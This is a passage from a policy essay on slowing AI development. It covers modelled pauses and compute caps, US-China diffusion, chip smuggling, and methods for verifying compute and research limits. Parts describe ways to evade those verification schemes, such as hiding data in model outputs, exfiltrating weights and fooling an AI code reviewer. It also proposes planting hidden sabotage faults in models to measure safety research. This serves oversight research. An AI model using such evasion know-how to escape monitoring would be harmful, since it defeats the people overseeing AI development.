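In Gan's scenario, $g$ is 8.3%. At the start of the period, the hazard still to come is 1.39 and a month's pause adds 0.0024, so the pause removes nearly 50 times as much hazard as it adds. By month 15 of 18, it removes only about 1.6 times as much as it adds. From about month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the systems in use are too dangerous and too little of the path remains to benefit from what researchers learn.

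These inputs are assumptions, most of them from a worked example by AI Futures Project. The period runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts at almost everything. At full speed it takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, which strict regulation would cut to about 40%. Gan treated that regulation as a year's pause and set the productivity of safety research so that the model produced the same fall in risk. The model therefore shows only what follows if AI Futures Project is right that delay works, and is not evidence that it does.

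A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. It also cites much lower estimates of the danger, including medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. If every hazard shrinks in the same proportion, the comparison between gain and loss stays the same, but there is less to gain. With a full-speed risk of 5%, the same one-year pause would reduce it to about 1.9%.

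Early pauses are better in Gan's scenario, whereas AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in AI development. The difference comes mainly from Gan's assumption that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout. If stronger models make safety research much more productive, a later pause can be more valuable. Amodei's claim that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI supports pausing later. But a company that waits for the best moment may find that its systems are already too dangerous to leave running.

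### What a cap on research would do

Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. Cutting the share of compute used for capability research from 50% to 15% would leave

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{0.50}} \approx 0.55,$$

or 55% of the speed at the same capability and date. At that speed, 18 months of progress would seem to take 33. But Gan also assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months, and this growth makes up for much of the cut. The period would take about 25 months, a delay of seven. AI Futures Project's rough estimate of a year for a 15% cap started from a higher research share and used a different model.

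The table applies Gan's equations to four ways of dividing a company's compute, ignoring rivals. Customers get the rest.

| Capability research | Safety research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 18 months | 75% |
| 15% | 5% | 25 months | 58% |
| 50% | 25% | 18 months | 46% |
| 15% | 25% | 25 months | 25% |

On these assumptions, using more compute for safety without slowing down would reduce the risk more than a cap alone, and doing both would be much better than either. This is a problem for Larsen and Dean's proposal, which would give most of the freed compute to customers and so reduce the risk less. The ranking depends on how much extra compute speeds up safety research, which is another quantity nobody has measured. Gan assumes that five times the safety compute makes researchers learn about 1.6 times as fast.

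Growing compute also allows a more radical plan, which Gan calls "learn-then-replay". A company spends a year using all its compute for safety research, then resumes development at the original speed. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research takes only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and most of the rest can go to safety.

### When one country slows alone

None of this accounts for a rival that keeps going. In Gan's two-country model, the follower progresses partly through its own research, at speed $a$, and partly through diffusion, which closes a fixed share $\delta$ of the gap $G$ each month. If the leader halts when the gap is $G_0$ and the follower's own speed stays constant, the follower catches up after

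$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy, so the last stretch is the slowest. Gan assumes a follower six months behind that would need 12 months to catch a halted leader. For both figures to hold, diffusion must supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. The 81% is therefore an inference from two rough judgements, and it is sensitive to them. In the constant-speed version, a lead of four months and the same catch-up time would imply 94%, and a lead of eight months 58%.

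In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. The first figure is based mainly on Epoch AI's comparisons of released models, which may understate the lead because American companies often keep their best models internal for months. The second draws on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimated that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. The institute estimated that this should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies close about half of that gap through distillation.

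Gan's 12 months and ChinaTalk's 13 to 14 are similar partly by coincidence. Gan's figure is the time a follower needs to reach a frontier that has stopped moving, while ChinaTalk's is how far China would trail a moving frontier without help. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls the first a forward-looking gap and the second a backward-looking gap, and considers the first more uncertain because it requires a forecast. Still, both estimates imply that an American slowdown would slow China too.

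If a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, gives the United States a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth roughly three months. Cutting the research share from 50% to 15% would give up 1.7 doublings, or five to six months. That would leave about seven months, and if distillation still erased half of the remainder, the United States would keep a lead of three to four months. This agrees with ChinaTalk's conclusion that restricting American companies' inputs would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

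Delaying releases would probably affect the American lead less than slowing research would. If American companies kept new models to themselves for another six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from. But capability research would continue inside the American companies, so the delay would protect against misuse more than against loss of control.

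Other recent estimates are similar. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the gap at three to six months and quotes one researcher's estimate that it could almost double without distillation. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a gap of six and a half months and the same 16-fold compute advantage as ChinaTalk, so the two probably rely on much of the same evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could reach nine months as American companies block distillation and the government restricts chip rentals.

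The new chip rules should also slow China's own research. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, rented chips supply nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost all of these chips, its own research would slow by about a quarter under the square-root rule. In Gan's model, a slowdown of that size lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, while halving diffusion lengthens it to almost 15. Anthropic argues that closing both loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so the upper end of its estimate should be treated with caution.

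China would catch up much sooner if it depended less on American work than these estimates suggest. In Gan's model, the follower catches up in 7.6 months if diffusion supplies only 41% of its initial progress, and in six months if it supplies none. A country that planned a year-long pause based on the 81% figure could lose its lead halfway through.

### Domestic rules that raise global risk

A rule that makes the leader safer can still make the world less safe. In Gan's scenario, a ceiling on monthly risk cuts the danger posed by the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%, and allowing only older models to assist AI research cuts it to 68%. These results change when a follower is racing the leader.

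| What the leader does | Global risk if the first country to finish ends the danger from both | Global risk if each country remains dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Develops at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Keeps monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Uses 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |

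The ceiling and the older-model rule slow the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most capable. The follower then nearly catches up when both are highly capable, and Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast, so for a time the world has two very dangerous programmes instead of one. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay over the whole period, so the leader keeps more of its lead at the end.

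This is a serious warning for AI Futures Project, which prefers a risk ceiling in the long run and has also suggested the older-model rule. But Gan tested selected versions of each rule, and a milder version might do better. The finding also depends on the assumption in the table's middle column, that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other, for example by a defensive intervention. Without that assumption, neither rule raises the risk, and the other measures in the table lower the risk only to 86% or 94%. A much stricter limit, allowing 0.85% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety, would lower it to 67% but use up almost the whole lead. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader normally does, the 94% in the last row would fall to 62%. The leader could gain a lot, then, by sharing its safety research, provided that this did not also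 speed up the follower's capability research.

### The benefits people would wait for

A slowdown also deprives people of the benefits of better AI. If safety research is only just productive enough for learn-then-replay to keep hazard below Gan's ceiling, there is still an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. But the version with the most safety research gives customers nothing for 30 months, which hardly any company could survive. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, seven and a half months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1%.

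Gan reports lost services and catastrophe risk separately and does not say how much loss of service a given reduction in risk would justify. The economist Charles Jones addressed this trade-off in 2024, asking how much existential risk people should accept in return for the growth AI could bring. The answer depends heavily on whether AI would mainly raise incomes or also extend lives. Someone already comfortable has little reason to risk death for a higher income, but a person with an incurable disease may reasonably accept a large risk for a cure.

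In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom weighs the benefits and harms of delay for people alive today. He compares developing AI to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. Waiting is also dangerous for the patient, so the best time to operate depends on how quickly the surgeon's preparations improve the odds. The analogy describes the trade-off fairly, but unlike a patient, who can refuse surgery, most people would have no say in when a company builds superintelligence.

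Delay also prolongs exposure to dangers from sources other than AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) distinguish state risk, which comes from remaining at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing new technology. They also discuss the common claim that humanity is in a "time of perils", which it will either survive and become secure or not survive at all. If advanced AI could end that period safely, each year of waiting would add another year of risk from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. But the same AI might first make those dangers worse.

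We can set an upper limit on how many people alive today would die because of a delay by assuming that advanced AI would otherwise prevent all deaths at once. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Assuming also that a catastrophe would kill everyone, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. Gan's pause lowers the risk by about three points, even if the risk at full speed is only 5%. A ten-year delay that lowered the risk by one point would lose far more lives than it saved.

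Longtermists, who give great moral weight to future generations, would accept that ten-year delay. In his earlier essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that preventing extinction matters far more than getting the benefits of technology sooner, because our descendants could settle much of space. If $10^{23}$ people could live in that future, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth $10^{17}$ lives on average, more than ten million times the number of people alive today.

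Critics have two main objections. The first is that an AI that killed everyone would still exist and might build a civilisation of its own, whereas an asteroid impact would leave Earth empty. This would be a disaster for everyone alive, but the AI might still settle space. The objection is persuasive only if such an AI would have experiences and values worth caring about, and nobody knows whether it would. The second objection is that nobody can predict how a policy will affect the distant future. That is a good reason to distrust the enormous numbers, but a weaker one for policies that prevent extinction, because humanity could not recover from it.

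The longtermist argument matters most for long delays with small safety benefits. For a delay of a year or two, the two sides could often settle their disagreement if they agreed on how much the risk would fall. Many advocates of faster development think it would hardly fall. They point out that cars, aircraft and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and corrected the faults they found, and they expect the same of AI. This is a good argument against keeping existing models from the public, but a weaker one against pausing the training of stronger models, since people would go on using the current ones and finding their faults during the pause.

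### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Companies could keep buying chips during a pause in development. When the pause ends, they could put far more compute into capability research than when it began, and progress would resume at a much faster pace. AI Futures Project compares this accumulated compute to "dry tinder".

Gan's equations imply that if compute keeps doubling every six months and the company returns to a 50% research share, the 18 months of progress would take 11 months after a one-year pause, six and a half months after a two-year pause, and about one month after a five-year pause. The effect is probably smaller, because companies forbidden to train better models would have less reason to buy chips. But they would still need chips to serve their customers, and they could later use many of them for research.

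Gan's risk figures leave out most of the danger from rapid progress after a pause ends abruptly. The model's step hazard depends only on the distance covered, so in the model a month of very rapid progress adds no more risk than a year and a half of the same progress at an ordinary pace. In practice, people would have almost no time during that month to test one system before the next arrived. The estimates of what a pause gains are therefore too optimistic if it ends abruptly.

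A government could avoid the jump by keeping a limit on research after the pause. To resume at the original pace, a company would have to limit capability research to 12.5% of its compute after a one-year pause, and to about 0.05% after a five-year pause. The 0.05% limit would be hard to enforce because an auditor's ordinary margin of error would be many times larger. AI Futures Project proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with the chips accumulated under international agreements, which could last much longer than a domestic pause.

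### Measurements that would narrow the disagreement

The most useful thing to measure would be how productive safety research is. Researchers could plant known faults in a series of models, such as a hidden tendency to sabotage code, and ask separate teams to find and remove them with different amounts of time and compute. If the share of missed faults fell quickly with more time, the case for delay would be stronger. Repeating the exercise with each new generation of models would also show whether knowledge gained on weaker models carries over to stronger ones, which Gan assumes and supporters of a ban doubt. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the results would probably be somewhat too optimistic.

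The current crackdown on distillation is a natural experiment on diffusion, but a clear result will take time. Suppose the crackdown halves diffusion while the leader keeps a constant speed. In a simple version of Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its progress from diffusion would be about eight months behind after half a year. A follower that gets only 41% from diffusion would be about seven months behind. Current estimates of the gap differ by more than the roughly one month between these two cases. Analysts would need at least a year of data, preferably including the dates when companies finish training their internal models, and they would have to separate the crackdown's effect from that of the chip rules that took effect at about the same time.

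Incident reports could help distinguish state hazard from step hazard. If serious incidents cluster in the first weeks after a company starts using a new model, most of the danger comes from the steps, and spreading them out adds little risk. If incidents continue at a steady rate throughout a model's use, waiting adds more risk. Companies could also publish how much their research slowed when they paused training or moved staff and compute to safety work in 2026. This would test the square-root rule behind the estimates for a cap.

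## Can the use of computing power be monitored?

A cap on research compute or a treaty limit on training gains little time if a rival can secretly ignore it. Most proposals for verification, meaning checks that do not rely on trust, therefore start with the chips. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argued that compute is a better point of control than data, algorithms or finished models. Ansari (2026) summarises their reasons in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Large training runs are detectable because they need a lot of hardware and electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply a particular buyer, and anyone with the right records can count the computing operations. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because people can copy them without taking the original.

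Monitoring is also easier because so few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*).

A monitoring body would have to find existing chips, track where new ones go, and establish what all of them compute. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international agreements into roughly these three tasks. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of chip locations, but two list no method for finding hidden chips. Audited disclosure by companies (VCAD) would not help states find hidden chips, because it starts with the chips that a company declares.

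### Finding hidden chips

A cluster with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat. The equipment that removes this heat is visible in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, such a cluster fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs an array of tall cooling towers or large water chillers. That would look odd, because only 3% of American commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower. A cluster equivalent to 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one equivalent to 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

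Satellites seem to have a practical detection limit of about 10 megawatts for data centres. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may well do better than one public study, but the test is weak evidence about data centres whose owners try to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined state might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult.

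Electricity records are another way to find data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern, so an inspector would still have to look inside. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is few enough to inspect, but the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. The records also have to come from utilities, and a government with something to hide could falsify them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) divides methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected state, those that need its approval, and those that need rules about the hardware itself.

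A verifier can also take the total number of chips ever made and subtract those that are accounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but had identified the buildings that house only 15%. Further research could probably trace most of the rest and leave about a million unexplained. But such counts can contain errors of the same size. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed about a million H100-equivalents that it had counted by mistake, all from its category for other owners, which is also where hidden chips would be. A count this uncertain cannot rule out a secret cluster of 100,000 chips.

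People may be the best source of information about such a cluster, because somebody has to build, power and run it. Six of the eight proposals use human sources, such as protected whistleblowers or interviews, or at least satellite images that could confirm a tip. But a site with 100 chips needs very few staff, so fewer people could report it.

### Following new chips

Tracking new chips is easier because each one is made in a known factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips in the more advanced classes. A registry would give each chip an identity at the factory and record every later transfer, and inspectors would compare the entries with the chips they find in data centres. If a factory refused to take part, states could withhold the equipment it needs. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for now because it would have to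 be so large and complex.

Registries depend on honest paperwork, but physics can supply an independent check on location. A trusted server sends a chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time $t$, the chip is at most

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

away, where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai could not answer a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away, in less than 25 milliseconds. A cheat can delay the reply and make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key and answering from another device. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under a million dollars over several years. For a measure this cheap, progress has been slow.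 Nvidia confirmed that it was working on a location tool but had not released it by October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

### How many chips are smuggled

American export controls are the biggest test so far of whether a government can track chips after their sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's AI compute. Indictments and investigative reporting support nearly 300,000 of the 660,000, and the rest comes from assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) had earlier estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone.

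The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this into 1.5 million B200 chips or 2.1 million of the older H200s, using only the chips' rated power. SemiAnalysis has not explained its method, and if its figure also includes power for servers and cooling, the number of chips would be lower.

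The diversion that Epoch AI could document equals about 1.5% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and its median estimate is about 3%. Nvidia calls smuggling minor and says that recent court cases involved less than half a percent of controlled products, but that figure excludes any smuggling that prosecutors have not found.

Estimates of chip smuggling based on trade records vary widely because they measure different things. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit, identified 50 suspicious shipments worth about 13.4 million dollars, but it counted only goods labelled as restricted chips in the records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, although errors in classifying goods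 might explain some of it. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against mixing up figures from court files, trade data and models.

American prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Supermicro diverted servers worth at least $510 million to China and used replica servers to fool inspectors. The men have not been convicted. If the allegation is true, an inspector who only reads labels can be deceived quite easily, and should instead check that each chip returns a digitally signed reply.

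A treaty registry might miss fewer chips than export controls do. Chinese authorities often ignore chip smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Under a treaty, China would have promised to police its own buyers. This would remove much of the problem of private smuggling, but it wouldn't stop the government itself from cheating.

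### Establishing what chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into checking that the declared work is what the operator says it is and checking that the same cluster does no undeclared work.

Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between the chips. Software trained on such records has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but most of its alarms would be false if training runs were rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs, and the software misclassified 5% of those and 5% of the other jobs, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only 16% of its alarms would be correct. Nobody has systematically tested how well it detects training that an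 operator has disguised.

Meters on the chips would give better evidence. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari describes two designs that would be harder to tamper with. In one, thousands of tiny security blocks each control an essential part of the chip and stop it when a licensed allowance of computation runs out. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that the blocks would need more transistors than this, because protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use also takes space. The other design passes all data to and from the chip through one guarded processor in a sealed case. This is easier to protect, but it might slow the chip down.

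By an estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and the chips would need another 4 years to become widespread. The second period may be too pessimistic. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. If every chip had a meter from a given day on, and sales had always grown at that rate and continued to do so, the share of all computing power without a meter after $m$ months would be

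$$2^{-m/9}.$$

The old chips' share of total computing power would fall to 40% after one year and 16% after two. But the old chips would still exist, and today's 20 million H100-equivalents are enough for 2,000 clusters of the size that satellites can barely detect. Fast growth also doesn't shorten the time needed to develop metered chips. If AI surpasses the best human researchers in 2027, as some forecasters expect, these chips will come too late for the first agreement.

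A verifier can check declared training work without a special meter by re-running a sample of it. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters and gives the verifier a hash of each copy. A hash is a short code calculated from data. The same data always give the same hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash. Later the verifier picks an interval at random, and the developer hands over the copies from its start and end, along with the training data used in between. If a trusted cluster repeats the calculation and gets the second copy, the declared work was genuine.

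As with compute disclosures, the verifier only needs to check a random sample. With 3,200 samples, it has a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, regardless of how many records there are. In practice, though, chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so repeating an honestly reported computation may not give exactly the same result. The developer also has to let somebody repeat its most valuable work, which is why researchers suggest doing this on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

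### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

Re-running establishes that declared work took place, but not that the operator did nothing else. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap with a device on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The device hashes all data passing through it. The inspector keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the data. When the inspector picks a hash, the operator sends the matching inputs and outputs to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks whether it gives the same hash.

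An operator could still try to hide messages in ordinary traffic, for example in unused parts of data packets or in the pauses between them. The device therefore overwrites the parts of each packet that senders can choose freely and releases packets on a fixed schedule. It combines random values from both parties, so neither can control the result. Optical splitters, which send part of the light in a cable down a second path, let each side check what the other's equipment does. The two sides never have to trust the same processor, which matters because nobody knows how to prove that a chip contains no hidden flaw.

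The hashes protect the operator's secrets only if each one covers enough text. Each token has about 200,000 possible values, so an inspector who receives one hash per token could work out the text by trying every possible token. Cankaya and colleagues recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens.

So far the device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python that handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times as much. Other groups have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed, so further engineering can probably close the gap. Storage also seems affordable. Even with very wasteful record-keeping, a year of data for 100,000 chips would need hard drives costing about 22.5 million euros, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

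The main weakness is the text that models produce. Because repeated runs do not match exactly, the facility has to accept small deviations, and an operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this comes to

$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 4 \times 10^{7}\ \text{bits per second}.$$

An operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days, so the present design would not stop the theft or concealment it is meant to prevent. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would fix this. DeepSeek has published software for doing so and reports little loss of speed, so the problem looks solvable. The next largest leaks would then be much smaller. For instance, an operator could send about a thousand bits a day by faking hardware failures.

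A thousand bits is far too little data to copy a model, but it is enough to pass on valuable research results. A company that secretly tested 1,024 variants of an algorithm would need only 10 bits to report which one worked best. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that very small leaks require separate checks on how busy the chips are. Their design also assumes that there are no other connections, including radio signals and messages sent through the power supply, and relies on physical inspection to rule them out. Even if it worked perfectly, the design would be better at keeping a secret model inside a building than at preventing secret experiments there.

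### What works now

Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table combines those ratings with the evidence above.

| Method | What it can establish | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large clusters are | Works above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites |
| Electricity records | Which sites draw large, steady power | Works for a rough search | Needs honest utilities |
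| Inspections | Which chips are present and switched on | Works now | Needs a lot of staff |
| Cloud providers' records | Who rents how much computing power | Works now | Misses privately owned chips |
| Chip registry | Who holds each new chip | Feasible soon | False papers, older chips |
| Location check by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Feasible soon | Stolen keys |
| Re-running sampled work | Whether declared work is genuine | Needs research | Inexact repetition, trade secrets |
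| Metering on the chip | How much a chip has computed | Needs research | Years of development |
| Traffic fingerprinting | Whether undeclared results leave a cluster | A design with one simulation | Messages hidden in model outputs |
| Joint approval by several states before a run can start | Whether all of them consented | Speculative | No prototype |

Current methods can locate chips and show whether they are switched on, but methods for establishing what chips compute without exposing trade secrets are not ready. Koopmanschap and Barten are nonetheless confident about chips in monitored buildings, because inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. Cutting the power works well for enforcing a ban on training, but it is less useful for pacing, where companies are supposed to keep serving customers and doing safety research with the same chips.

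Chips may not need perfect security. Ansari argues that they should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, and nuclear inspectors take the same approach. A state with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be impractical and would leave traces. A flaw inserted at the factory is a more serious danger, since it would affect every chip in the series.

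Researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere have begun to work on these choices together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad goals into checkable claims. For example, inspectors cannot check a promise to develop AI responsibly, so a government might instead promise not to train models above a certain size in a certain building. The paper discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Judging by the names, inspections would be an example of the first, re-running sampled work of the second, and traffic recorders or metered chips of the third. If so, only the first is largely available now. Shih and colleagues stress that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research and testing.

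### How a compute threshold erodes

Most of these methods serve to enforce a compute threshold, which better algorithms gradually undermine. If efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year, a capability that takes $F_0$ operations today will take

$$F(t) = \frac{F_0}{g^{t}}$$

after $t$ years. The yearly factor is uncertain. MIRI's draft agreement assumes about three, at which rate a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations today would need about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ in two years. With a factor of six it would need about $2.8 \times 10^{24}$. Even that may be too low if AI speeds up the research. If efficiency gains doubled their pace, as METR found for Anthropic's models overall, a factor of three would become nine. The requirement would then fall to about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$.

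The erosion also makes detection harder, because a smaller run fits in a smaller building. The table gives the time each cluster would need at its theoretical full speed, but real runs take considerably longer.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | $10^{26}$ operations (today) | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ (in two years, $g = 3$) | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ (in two years, $g = 6$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days | 1.3 days | 8 hours |
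| 10,000 | 116 days | 13 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 4 months | 1 month |
| 100 | 32 years | 3.5 years | 11 months |

Satellites would probably miss a cluster of 1,000 chips. Today this hardly matters for a training run of $10^{26}$ operations, because a cluster that small would need more than three years to finish it. In two years, a cluster of the same size could produce an equally capable model within months. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so the same computing power gives off less heat. An agreement that relies on finding hidden data centres therefore becomes much weaker within a few years, even if every detection method keeps working as well as it does now.

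Spreading a training run over many sites makes it even harder to detect. New training methods need far less communication between chips, and startups have used them to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. They weaken any rule based on single clusters, and providers who each see only part of a run would have to share information to recognise it. But the run still needs its full number of chips, so a registry of every chip is more robust than a search for large buildings.

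Some gains in capability never count towards the threshold. A company can train a large model, keep it private, and distil it into a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, and a model can become more capable by computing for longer before it answers.

The obvious remedy is to update the threshold, but whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to watch only the leading developers has to raise it, because the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. One who wants to keep a particular dangerous capability under control has to lower it, because the compute needed to reach that capability falls about threefold a year. After two years, a threshold of $10^{26}$ would rise to $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ in the first case and fall to $1.1 \times 10^{25}$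 in the second, a difference of more than a hundredfold. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also differ widely. The four that name a limit would prohibit training above thresholds ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations, a gap equal to more than six years of progress at the same threefold rate.

European law lets the Commission change the threshold but contains no formula for doing so. An automatic yearly reduction, which officials could correct when better estimates appear, would avoid much of the delay but would also bring a growing number of harmless users under the rules. Ansari cites a warning that metering strict enough to stop attacks with miniature AI systems would disrupt many academic and business uses.

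Better accounting would help with the loopholes, for example by adding the private model's compute to that of the smaller model distilled from it. Ansari expects that developers' compute thresholds will eventually need to be supplemented with tests of what models can do. Testers can only test the models that developers hand over, so this doesn't help with hidden models. For those, the only remedy that addresses the cause is to slow algorithmic research, most of which leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre.

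## Can AI research itself be monitored?

Inspectors who know the location of every chip could still miss a new training method that produces a more capable model on the same chips. Scher, who works on governance at MIRI, therefore argues that a lasting halt has to restrict research as well as chips. In his 2026 paper he examines how governments could verify such restrictions.

MIRI's draft agreement separates controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, from banned research, which must stop. Scher leaves governments to decide what belongs in each category and studies only how to enforce the ban. Because the two kinds of research need similar skills and equipment, he proposes that organisations doing controlled research declare themselves and accept inspection. He also wants to detect states that do banned research in secret data centres and academics who continue it with little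 money.

### What inspectors could do

Scher lists 28 methods, and the table gives six of them.

| Method | Aimed at | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Secret projects | An American financial regulator has paid over $2 billion since 2010 | Somebody has to know and dare to report |
| Searches at short notice | Secret projects | The Chemical Weapons Convention, though no state has yet used this right | Inspectors need a suspicion to start from |
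| Resident auditors | Declared organisations | American nuclear plants since 1978 | Auditors see only declared work |
| Review of all code by AI | Declared organisations | Software that looks for bugs | Researchers may bypass or fool the reviewer |
| Registration of research plans | Declared organisations | Clinical trials | Nobody can reliably predict where research will lead |
| Screening of prompts and outputs | Declared chips | AI companies' own misuse filters | Disguised requests and undeclared chips |

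Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be most effective against secret projects. Governments could set up reporting channels and interviews fairly soon. He prefers automated checks for declared organisations, though some of these still need a lot of development. An AI reviewer could read a company's code and experiment logs and report only suspected breaches to inspectors, so they would not see the company's other secrets. The inspectors would still have to confirm that the reviewer had received all the code.

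### Whether research needs enough compute to be noticed

Researchers have to test most of their ideas on chips, which helps inspectors only if the tests are large. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, or around $10^{21}$ operations in total. At full theoretical speed, eight H100s perform that many operations in

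$$\frac{10^{21}}{8 \times 10^{15}} = 1.25 \times 10^{5}\ \text{seconds},$$

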